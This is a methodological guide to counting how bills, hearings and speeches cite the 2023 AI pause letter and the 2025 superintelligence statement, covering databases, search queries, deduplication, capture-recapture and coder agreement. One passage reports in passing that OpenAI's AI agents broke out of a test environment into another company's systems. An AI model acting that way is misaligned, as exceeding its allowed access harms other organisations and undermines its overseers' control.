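# Citations of AI Pause Letters and Superintelligence-Ban Statements in Official Documents, 2023 to 2026

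## The statements and the kinds of official document that cite them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems. In October 2025 it published a second, much shorter text asking for a prohibition on superintelligence. People have since quoted such appeals in bills, parliamentary debates, hearings and intergovernmental papers, and campaigners sometimes offer those quotations as proof that the appeals worked. Whether they prove that depends on what the official text cites and who is speaking in it.

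The pause letter of 2023 and the superintelligence statement of 2025 are the two core statements. A mention is a passage in an official document that names, quotes or unmistakably describes one of them. In the debate around these statements, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and "superintelligence" means a hypothetical AI that would outperform all humans at most or nearly all mental tasks.

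### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The wider public heard of the letter on 29 March. Fortune (2023) reported that day that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed.

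The signatories first call on all AI laboratories to pause, immediately and for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". They say the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor. If the laboratories cannot arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". A politician who cites the letter only as a plea for voluntary restraint, or only as a plea for a government ban, therefore leaves out half of what it asks for.

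The letter sets a minimum of six months for the pause but is vague about what would end it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The closest the letter comes to an exit condition is an earlier general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The signatories add that they do not want to pause AI development in general.

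"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also lists longer-term measures for policymakers, including new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm. An official could take up any of these without being interested in a pause. The letter's central demand was a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but GPT-4 no longer marks the frontier, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Someone who cites the letter in 2026 is therefore usually recalling a past warning.

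The Institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, a figure best treated as approximate. Some early names were false because someone shared the letter before its embargo ended and pranksters added people who had not signed, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged in a set of answers two days after the press coverage. It also acknowledged there that not every signatory agrees with the Institute on everything. For its open letters in general, the Institute says it uses email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its data team.

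### The superintelligence statement

The second core statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is thirty words long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause letter, it sets no minimum term. It also leaves open how to measure consensus or buy-in and who would decide that the conditions had been met.

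The Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, calls it a ban in the headline of its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Russell signed the statement but does not accept that word. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. "Conditional prohibition" is the safest short description, because an official who leaves out the conditions changes the demand.

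The signatories are politically much more diverse than those of 2023. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's founding researchers, joined them. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed, as did Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The former members of Congress signed as individuals. A politician's signature is not an act of a legislature, so it does not count as a mention.

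The statement was released on 22 October 2025, as the Institute's newsletter of that month confirms. The organiser's other pages show the wrong date, with 22 September 2025 on its list of open letters and 27 March 2026 stamped on its copy of the launch press release. The signature totals also conflict. The newsletter reported almost 65,000 in the first month. The statement's own site shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the list of open letters shows 134,015. Neither page explains the difference, but the lower number may come from an earlier copy of the site, since the list includes a text from March 2026 and its figure must date from then or later.

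The Institute's definitions of superintelligence also differ a little. The preamble to the statement describes systems that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release uses "most cognitive tasks". Legislators may mean something else by the word. A British bill of September 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the relevant human authorities. This definition doesn't compare the system with human intellect. The shared word "superintelligence" is therefore weak evidence that a drafter worked from the Institute's text.

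### Texts that resemble them

Several other appeals circulate among the same people and offices, so it is easy to mistake a quotation from one of them for a quotation from a core statement.

When it is unclear which text a speaker means, the most common candidate is probably the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the American non-profit released on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause or a ban, which is partly why the heads of the leading AI companies could sign it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress, also signed. So did Bengio and Russell, so the names of signatories do not settle which text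 a speaker means. The title does not always help either, because the organisation now presents the same sentence as the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

More than 100 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies support the *Campaign Statement* of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators directly. The statement opens by paraphrasing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction, then calls on the government to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The British text does not call for a prohibition, although ControlAI itself does. Versions for other countries go further. The German version calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligent AI (one copy names Canada as the country that should negotiate it, apparently a leftover from another edition). A legislator's support for the statement therefore implies support for a prohibition in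 Germany but not in the UK.

British politicians have also written their own letters. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill against superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The letter's demand is close to that of the October 2025 statement, but the letter contains only the signatories' own words.

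*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, calls on the US government to support joint work between countries on technical and political methods for controlling the speed of "automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. It was published on 28 July 2026 with the support of two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. One copy lists 1,171 employees, and within days Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

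The employees want the means to slow down if needed, but do not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Some signatories have doubts even about the tools. One Google employee thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Nolan (2026) explains in the first sentence of *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, but the headline refers to "an AI slowdown plan". Advocates of a ban treat the employees' demand as a rival to their own. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing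 the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

Two newer texts will make it harder to tell which statement an official document is citing. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March 2026, would rule out AI systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown, and its backers publish it with a poll in which 69% of likely US voters favoured a conditional prohibition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute lists the declaration among its open letters, along with one from 2023 on licensing and one from 2024 that it wrote with The Elders, a group of former statesmen, so a speaker who refers only to "the Future of Life Institute's letter"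 may mean any of them.

### What an official document commits anyone to

Official documents differ greatly in force. The table ranks the main kinds, from those that bind people to those that bind nobody.

| Kind of document | Whose words they are | What they commit anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted law | The legislature's | People, companies or agencies must comply |
| Operative provision of a bill | The sponsors', until a chamber passes the bill | A duty, ban or request that takes effect only if the bill becomes law |
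| Findings of a bill | The sponsors', until a chamber passes the bill | Usually no duty; they give facts and reasons |
| Adopted resolution | A chamber's or assembly's, by vote | Usually a position or a request without legal force |
| Minister's answer | The government's | A statement of policy, which the government can later change |
| Committee report | The members who agree to it | Recommendations that the government may decline |
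| Staff analysis | Researchers or lawyers who serve the legislature | Nothing; it informs members |
| Floor speech | One member's | Nothing beyond that member's own position |
| Witness testimony | The witness's | Nothing on the legislature's part |
| Expert report to an international body | The experts' | Nothing on any state's part, unless states adopt it |

The difference between findings and operative provisions matters most for statements like these. Many American bills, including the US Senate bill S. 4214, begin with findings, which set out what the sponsors believe to be true and why they want a law. The operative provisions follow and contain the orders and prohibitions. Removing the findings would not change what the law requires, although a court might use them to interpret an unclear clause.

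An open letter fits naturally into a bill's findings, as evidence that many people asked for a measure on a given date. It has no obvious place in an operative provision, but a drafter can still use a statement's substance there without naming it, for instance by copying the 2025 statement's two conditions into the clause that says when a ban ends. A bill may therefore cite a statement in its findings, borrow from it in its operative provisions, or do both.

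The ranking of bills assumes that they pass. Until then, even an operative ban shows only its sponsors' position. An adopted resolution is better evidence of the legislature's position than the findings of a bill that never reached a vote, because a whole chamber has voted on it. Britain's private member's bills, which members introduce without the government's backing, are an extreme case. Such bills rarely become law, and members often use them to draw attention to an issue and put pressure on ministers, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out.

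### A witness's citation and a legislature's

Committees publish what witnesses say and submit at hearings. A witness may cite the pause letter as support, but committee members need not agree with it or even have noticed it. Sometimes the witness signed the letter or works for the organisation that wrote it, so the citation comes from the letter's own supporters. The transcript still appears under the committee's name, and a search for the letter's title will find it as easily as it would find a statute that cited the letter.

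More people have to act for a legislature to cite the letter. Someone must write the reference into a draft, the sponsors must keep it there, and a majority must vote for the text that contains it. Since each of them could have removed it, the citation is at least evidence that people with power over the wording thought the letter would help their case. A citation in a member's speech falls in between, because it is the choice of a single elected person.

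The count does not yet show whether a mention means that the statement changed anything. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety publicly state a modest aim for their statements, which is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures share a concern. A mention in a hearing is fair evidence of that common knowledge. Showing influence requires evidence that an official body did or considered something it would not have without the statement.

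Official mentions of a statement can be poor evidence of its influence, as with the British bill of September 2026. ControlAI drafted the bill, and its sponsor, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supports ControlAI's campaign statement. The bill followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. When Miotti argues for a ban, he cites that break-out, an Anthropic engineer's resignation and the superintelligence statement of October 2025 close together. A member of parliament could use the same material in a speech, which would count as a mention of the superintelligence statement but would not show whether Sobel would have introduced his bill without it.

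## How to find, count and classify the mentions

Counting the mentions takes six steps. A researcher decides what to look for and where, searches, reads every hit in context, removes duplicates, classifies what is left, and reports the total beside a denominator such as the number of AI bills in the same period. Most mistakes happen during the search and the reading. Legislators sometimes quote the statements without naming them, and in American politics "AI moratorium" can also mean a ban on state AI laws, which is unrelated to either statement.

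### Fixing the statements, the dates and the records

The search starts at 22 March 2023 for the pause letter and 22 October 2025 for the superintelligence statement. A hit from before the relevant date is about something else.

The end date needs more care because official publishers work at different speeds. Hansard, the official report of the UK Parliament, puts a member's words online within about three hours and the full record the next morning. According to GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings*, most hearings appear on GovInfo, the online archive of the US Government Publishing Office, between two months and two years after they take place. A researcher who stops counting in October 2026 can therefore read almost everything MPs have said in debates about the superintelligence statement, but a hearing held by a US committee in November 2025 might not reach GovInfo until November 2027. The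 total will understate American testimony, especially testimony that mentions the newer superintelligence statement.

It also helps to decide in advance what counts as an unmistakable description. A workable rule is that the passage must include the statement's demand and one other identifying detail, such as the date, the organiser or a signatory. "The six-month pause that Elon Musk and others called for" meets this rule, but "Experts have called for a pause" does not, because many experts have. Naming a signatory without the demand is also not enough, since several people signed more than one of these appeals.

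### What each database covers and misses

A count of zero applies only to the records searched, so the researcher has to list them. Six services cover many of the relevant records. GovInfo holds federal documents. Congress.gov is the Library of Congress's legislative site, and a public table gives the starting dates of its collections (Library of Congress, 2021). Hansard holds British debates. LegiScan tracks bills in Congress and the fifty states. AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, collects AI laws and policies, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes its scope. Overton is a commercial index of policy documents that universities and think tanks use to see where governments cite them.

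| Service | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GovInfo | Federal bills, the Congressional Record since 1994, selected hearings since 1995 | Hearings that committees do not release there; words on scanned pages, which only the PDF shows |
| Congress.gov | Federal bill text since 1993, the daily Congressional Record since 1995 | State legislation |
| Hansard | Debates in both Houses, Westminster Hall, bill committees, written ministerial statements | Written answers since October 2014; select committee evidence, which is on the Committees website |
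| LegiScan | Bills and resolutions in Congress and all fifty states | Speeches and testimony |
| Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA | Recent AI bills in Congress, with full text | Most documents from other countries; successive versions of a bill |
| Overton | More than 22 million policy documents from over 2,700 sources | Much primary legislation |

Testimony is the hardest of these records to search. The Congressional Record does not contain the text of committee hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History*, so a search of floor debates will miss testimony. GovInfo has only the hearings that each committee chooses to release through it, and its text files leave out scanned pages. If a witness attached a printout of the pause letter to her testimony, the letter might appear in the PDF but not in the text file. For recent hearings, the committee's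 own website is the better place to start.

The record of floor debates contains both words that members spoke and words that they only inserted, according to GovInfo's *Congressional Record*. A member can insert a whole open letter without reading any of it aloud. The researcher should count the letter as a mention but mark it as an insertion, because members in the chamber may not have heard it.

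In Britain, searching only Hansard misses all the written questions that members tabled about the pause letter in 2023. Hansard stopped publishing answers to written questions in October 2014, and Parliament keeps the questions and answers in a separate database.

AGORA suits a search of AI bills in Congress, which it covers comprehensively, but a low count for Britain or China would mostly reflect how few British and Chinese documents it holds. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which classifies the collection with a language model, puts it at roughly 1,000 documents, most of them American, federal and in English. Anyone can download the June 2026 edition of Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), a 37-megabyte file with the text of every document, and run searches that the website does not offer.

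Overton, a tool for finding citations in policy documents, is poorly suited to finding mentions of open letters. Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* explains that the software splits each document into paragraphs and scores them for signs of a reference, such as italics, author names or "et al." It then looks up the promising ones in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works, or in Overton's own index of policy documents. A letter on a campaign group's website is not a scholarly work, so the software can match it only if Overton has indexed it as a policy document. The company's targets of at least 98% accuracy and at least 80% completeness are for scholarly references and do not apply to open letters.

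Searching for signatories instead of titles does not solve the problem. Overton detects a researcher's name by first looking for an academic institution on its list, so it would miss a passage about Elon Musk with no university nearby. A team at the United Nations University (UNU) tried to trace its own work in Overton and needed five searches because no single one found every mention.

Overton's coverage is also uneven. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 17.5 million Overton documents and found scholarly references in 7.7% of them and references to other policy documents in 10.6%. These shares varied considerably by country, language and type of source, so differences in citation counts between countries partly reflect differences in Overton's coverage. Its plain keyword search is still useful for finding reports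 by international bodies, which the other five services barely cover. Overton makes no special effort to track primary legislation, so it is the wrong place to look for bills.

The coverage documentation for the six services lists no ready-made count of mentions of either core statement. The services supply only the means to make one, though someone may already have done so from their data.

### Searching for a statement that nobody names

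The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, shows why one search is not enough. Its findings mention both core statements. Finding (2)(E) gives the pause letter's title and a long extract. Finding (2)(F) quotes the demand of the superintelligence statement without naming its title or organiser, and attributes it only to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio "and other technology leaders". The Future of Life Institute's name appears nowhere in the bill.

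| Search string | What it finds in S. 4214 |
|---|---|
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | The pause letter |
| "Statement on Superintelligence" | Nothing |
| "Future of Life Institute" | Nothing |
| "more powerful than GPT-4" | The pause letter |
| "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | The superintelligence statement |
| "the development of superintelligence" | The superintelligence statement and an unrelated remark by Sam Altman |

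A search by title would find the bill's mention of the pause letter but miss its quotation from the newer statement. A search for the organiser's name would miss the bill entirely.

Searching for the statement's own words works better, but a short phrase can also match unrelated text. For example, "the development of superintelligence" appears in Altman's remark in finding (2)(D), which dates from 2023, two years before the superintelligence statement. Searching for "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" excludes it. A longer phrase is more likely to miss a real quotation. The drafters joined two passages of the pause letter with an ellipsis, so a search for the letter's original wording across that join would fail. Five to eight words from the middle of a sentence are usually about right. Other good search phrases are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" from the pause letter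 and "strong public buy-in" from the superintelligence statement, each combined with "AI" or "superintelligence" to exclude documents on other subjects.

Speakers in a debate are less likely to quote word for word. They tend to recall a famous name and the gist, and for that the researcher needs a proximity search. GovInfo's *Search Query Operators* explains that near/10 finds two terms within ten words of each other, in either order. A query such as *Musk near/30 pause* should catch a senator who remembers who signed and what they wanted but has forgotten the title. The number is essential, because GovInfo treats "near" on its own as an ordinary word. An asterisk stands for any ending, so *superintelligen\** covers both the noun and the adjective. A collection code limits the search to one kind of record: BILLS for bills, CREC for the daily Congressional Record, CHRG for hearings. A full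 query for testimony would be:

`collection:chrg "Pause Giant AI Experiments" publishdate:range(2023-03-22,)`

According to LegiScan's *Full Text Search*, the engine indexes the whole text of about 175,000 bills a year. It matches phrases in quotation marks exactly and other words by their roots, so wildcards are neither necessary nor possible. If the researcher enters a date from an old session while searching only current ones, LegiScan returns an empty list. Anyone looking for a state resolution from 2023 therefore has to switch to earlier sessions first, or they may mistake the empty list for evidence that no such resolution exists.

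The researcher should save every query with its date, settings and number of hits, including those that returned nothing. Without that log, nobody else can repeat the count or tell whether a higher total next year comes from new mentions or better searching.

### Reading each hit

Broad searches return many unrelated documents, and in the United States the main cause is the word "moratorium". In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and both sides called this the AI moratorium. *AI Civil Rights Act*, printed in the Congressional Record under Merkley's name, contains a Senate speech of 3 June 2025 attacking that proposal. A broad search could return it because it mentions the risks of AI and an "AI moratorium", and uses "letter" and "moratorium" in the same sentence. But the letter is from state attorneys general who want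 Congress to reject the ban on state laws.

The speech also shows that official text can be wrong. The speaker says he wrote the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024, so the Record may list the wrong senator, one with a similar name. In such cases, the researcher should enter the name as printed and flag the doubt.

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Resolution No. 425* (2026) is the same kind of false positive. It urges Congress to drop any federal law that would impose a moratorium on state AI regulation, because its sponsors want AI to be regulated. Software that sorted documents by keyword and tone would probably classify the resolution as an attack on the pause letter, which it never mentions.

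Researchers can usually sort hits that mention a moratorium by what the moratorium would stop. If it would stop state legislation, they can discard the hit unless the document separately refers to a core statement. If it would stop the training of AI systems, the hit is a candidate. If it would stop the construction of data centres, they have to read the whole document, as S. 4214 shows.

Searching for "superintelligence" also produces false positives. California's Assembly Concurrent Resolution 96, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces, endorses 23 principles from a January 2017 meeting of researchers and others at Asilomar, organised by the Future of Life Institute. The last principle concerns superintelligence. The resolution therefore matches on both the word and the organiser, but it mentions neither core statement.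 A legislator proposed it in June 2023, so it could not have cited the 2025 statement. AGORA's summary of the resolution was generated by software and had not yet been reviewed by an editor, which is another reason to read the full text before classifying it.

Secondary sources are useful for finding candidate mentions but unreliable for recording their details. *An “AI Summer” in California?*, a note by Wang and Rosenquist for the law firm Littler, describes a 2023 California Assembly resolution that asks the federal government for the same pause as the pause letter. The note calls the resolution AJR 16, but the correct number is AJR 6. It also abbreviates Senate Concurrent Resolution 17 as "SRC 17" instead of "SCR 17". If one researcher copied "AJR 16" from the note and another copied "AJR 6" from the legislature's website, a merged list would count one resolution twice.

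Wang and Rosenquist also describe the resolution as proposed, then write that the Assembly "is sending copies" of it to the president and Congress. A resolution normally contains an instruction to send copies, and the clerk carries it out only if the legislature adopts the text. The number, date and status of each entry should therefore come from the official record, even when a lawyer's summary led to it.

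### Removing duplicates

Each official document counts as one entry, no matter how many times it mentions a core statement or how many copies exist. S. 4214 mentions both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, so it is one entry with two mentions and counts toward both subtotals. The subtotals can therefore add up to more than the overall total.

Congress.gov holds the text of every published version of a bill, according to its *About Legislation Text*. A bill that passes both chambers may appear four or five times. All versions with the same number in the same Congress count as one entry, but the researcher should still compare them, because an amendment that deletes a reference to the pause letter is itself informative. AGORA does not archive successive versions, so it cannot be used for this comparison.

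Companion bills, which are introduced in the House and the Senate with the same or nearly the same text, can be counted as one mention or two. They have different sponsors and numbers, which is a reason to count two, but one drafter may have written the reference that both contain. The most transparent method is to count two, link them, and say how many pairs the total includes. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* has a column that shows whether a federal AI bill has a companion.

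A speech in Congress can turn up twice because GovInfo keeps the daily and bound editions of the *Congressional Record* as separate collections. According to an archived guide to the *Record*, the bound edition has continuous page numbers and somewhat edited and rearranged text. Page numbers therefore won't identify duplicates, and it is safer to match speeches by speaker and date.

A committee may post a witness's prepared statement on the day of the hearing and release the official volume a year later. The Tarlton Law Library at the University of Texas warns that the two can differ, partly because witnesses may edit their remarks for the official version. The hearing counts as one entry, with the official volume as its source once that exists. If the witness cut the reference to the pause letter from the official version, the entry should include a note about the change.

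Overton can list the same report more than once if it appears on different organisations' websites. Overton's *How we disambiguate policy documents* describes checks of titles, addresses and file contents, but these are made within each source. The Queensland University of Technology's library tells users to look for duplicates before exporting their results.

### Estimating what the search missed

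Even a careful search leaves some entries unfound. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it by catching fish twice. They mark the first catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the second. The method is called capture-recapture. If n1 is the number of entries in the first search, n2 the number in the second and m the number that both found, the estimated total is

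N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose, with invented figures, that one search finds 30 entries and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second search found 18 of the first search's 30 entries, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all entries, its 24 entries imply a total of about 40, which the formula gives as 30 × 24 / 18. The two searches together found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different entries, so an estimated four are still missing and the list is about 90% complete.

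The estimate depends on the two searches being independent, meaning that an entry found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Real searches rarely are. Two title searches in different databases will both find the documents that print the title and both miss those that quote the text without it. The overlap m is then too large, and because N is calculated by dividing by m, N comes out too low. With an overlap of 22 instead of 18, the same two searches would imply a total of about 33, with 32 already found, so the list would look almost complete just because the searches were alike.

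In the worst case, neither search can find some of the entries. If 20 more documents quoted the superintelligence statement without naming its title or organiser, as S. 4214 does, two title searches would miss all of them, and the formula would still give 40 when the true number was 60. The remedy is to make the second search as different from the first as possible. One researcher could search official databases for phrases while another, without seeing the results, follows leads from news reports, campaigners' websites and lawyers' notes to the official texts. Both must cover the same records and dates. If one searched only Congress and the other only Westminster, they would have no entries in common and the formula would divide by zero.

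The estimate is unstable when the searches find few entries. If two searches found eight and six entries, an overlap of two would imply a total of 24, while an overlap of three would imply 16. With so few entries, it is better to report only those found.

### Giving each mention a purpose

The five purpose codes describe what a speaker or drafter uses the statement for. Each mention gets one code. The examples here are invented.

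| Code | Decision rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The passage cites the statement in support of an action that it asks someone to take | "The government should do as the signatories ask and halt this work" |
| Warning | The passage cites the statement as evidence of danger and attaches no request | "A thousand experts have told us that we could lose control" |
| Enquiry | The passage asks what someone thinks of the statement or will do about it, and the speaker takes no side | "What assessment has the minister made of the open letter?" |
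| Rebuttal | The passage gives a reason against the statement's demand or its premises | "A six-month pause would only help our rivals catch up" |
| Background | None of the other rules applies | "Our next witness signed the open letter of March 2023" |

Many passages fit more than one rule, so the coder tries the rules in a fixed order: rebuttal, demand, enquiry, warning, background. If a witness shares the signatories' fears but thinks a pause would fail, her statement is coded "rebuttal" because she rejects what they ask for. The question "Will the minister now back the pause that these experts rightly propose?" is coded "demand" rather than "enquiry" because the speaker has taken a side. The order is somewhat arbitrary, but it matters that every coder uses the same one.

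Both mentions in S. 4214 are demands, because the sponsors cite the statements in findings that lead up to a moratorium. But the bill would halt the construction of data centres, which neither statement asks for. The label "demand" alone would make S. 4214 look like a bill to enact the pause letter, so a second column should record whether the official document asks for the same measure as the statement it cites.

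A third column records who is speaking: the legislature, a single member, a minister or a witness.

### Checking that two coders agree

If only one person assigns the codes, nobody can tell whether the rules work or whether that person simply has consistent habits. Two people should code the same mentions separately and then compare. The share of mentions on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because two coders who chose at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe the share that chance would produce, then

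kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

For a simple example, count "demand", "warning", "enquiry" and "rebuttal" as substantive and "background" as passing. Two coders sort 50 mentions, again with invented figures:

| | Second coder: substantive | Second coder: passing |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: substantive | 12 | 4 |
| First coder: passing | 4 | 30 |

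The two coders agree on 42 of the 50 mentions, so Po is 0.84. Each coder calls 16 mentions substantive (32%) and 34 passing (68%). By chance, they would both say "substantive" in 0.32 × 0.32 of cases and both say "passing" in 0.68 × 0.68, so Pe is about 0.565. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or about 0.63, which means their agreement is a little under two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

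That level of agreement is decent, and the eight disputed mentions can help improve the coding rules. The coders should reread them together, work out which rule failed, rewrite it, and test the new version on mentions that neither has seen. They should also calculate kappa for all five codes, because the two-way version doesn't show confusion between, say, a warning and a demand.

Kappa can fall while raw agreement rises. Suppose the coders agreed on 44 passing mentions and two substantive ones, and disagreed on four, two in each direction. They would agree on 92% of mentions, but because nearly all are passing, chance alone would produce about 85% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.46. This could easily happen with testimony if most references to the pause letter turn out to be biographical. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the coders are right, because both could make the same mistake,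 such as counting the Senate speech of June 2025 as a mention of the pause letter.

### Choosing a denominator

Thirty-six entries would be a lot among 100 AI bills and very few among 10,000. The count has to be compared with a total for the same kind of document, and published totals often cover a different kind. For instance, Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) covers only enacted laws in the G20 countries. S. 4214 was newly introduced when it cited the statements, so it should be compared with other introduced bills.

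MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 144 that became law. Dividing the number of mentions in introduced bills by the number of enacted laws would make the mentions look more than eight times as common as they are.

Definitions of an "AI bill" differ too. MultiState.ai counts 99 state AI laws for 2024, while *Policy and Governance*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 131, presumably because they use different definitions. A researcher can use either source, but switching between them from one year to the next would create a false trend.

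Citations can also seem to be trending upward simply because there are more documents. State legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and nearly twice as many in 2025. Suppose that four of the 2024 bills and eight of the 2025 bills had cited the pause letter (invented figures). Citations would have doubled, but the rate would have barely changed, from 6.3 to 6.6 per thousand bills. Mentions of AI in legislative debates have also grown, though less steeply. Stanford HAI counted 1,889 in the proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023.

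For most purposes, the best denominator comes from the same search engine as the count. After searching GovInfo's hearings for the pause letter, the researcher searches the same hearings, over the same dates, for "artificial intelligence". This also corrects for most of the publication delay, because a hearing that GovInfo has not yet released is missing from both numbers. With invented figures, the researcher might then write, "As of 7 October 2026, at least 12 of the 400 hearings on GovInfo that mention artificial intelligence also mention the pause letter."

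## Mentions in Congress: floor speeches, hearings and testimony

Outside the text of bills, only one clear mention of the pause letter was found in Congress. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, described it in a written statement for a series of Senate forums in 2023. At a Senate hearing that July, a senator dismissed a pause that "some of the experts" had written about, but he did not say which experts or which text he meant. Two of the letter's best-known signatories were witnesses at the hearing, and neither mentioned the letter.

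The number is low partly because it is based on few records: two hearings from 2023, written testimony for the second hearing, forum statements from the same year, and one floor speech from February 2026. It is a minimum for Congress, and a fuller search could easily raise it.

### The hearing of May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the date on the pause letter. Its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, called it the first in a series intended to write the rules of AI. The committee published the official volume, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising current AI systems. None of the three mentioned the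 letter in an opening statement, and Blumenthal did not raise it in his opening remarks or first questions.

Some of their testimony could still produce false matches in a search. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A proximity search for "GPT-4" and "months" would return that sentence, although it describes a delay OpenAI chose before the letter existed. Montgomery said that "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation". Given the date, she may well have had the pause letter in mind, but she named neither a text nor anyone calling for a halt. Her remark therefore does not meet the rule that a passage must contain the statement's demand and another identifying detail.

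Extinction also came up, again with no mention of an open letter. Blumenthal quoted Altman as saying that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied at length about jobs. Marcus then said that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not yet told the senators what that fear was.

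All three witnesses proposed alternatives to a pause. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, as in a clinical trial. Altman suggested licensing and testing models above a certain level of capability. His proposal comes closest to the letter because it also singles out the most powerful systems, but it would let developers who pass the tests continue, whereas the letter calls for every developer to stop for at least six months.

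The count for this hearing covers the opening statements and Blumenthal's first exchanges with the witnesses. The other twelve senators who attended had not yet asked questions at that point. Further entries are most likely to appear in their questions, and next most likely in the written questions and answers on pages 86 to 174 of the volume.

Blumenthal also put ten papers into the record. One is a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute dated 15 May 2023, the day before the hearing. It probably refers to the pause letter, which the Institute had published less than two months earlier. Authorship alone does not make it a mention, however, so it remains a candidate until someone checks its text, which begins on page 1459. A letter from Stability AI, dated 13 May, is a weaker candidate. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, had signed the pause letter, but the company's letter may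 be about something else.

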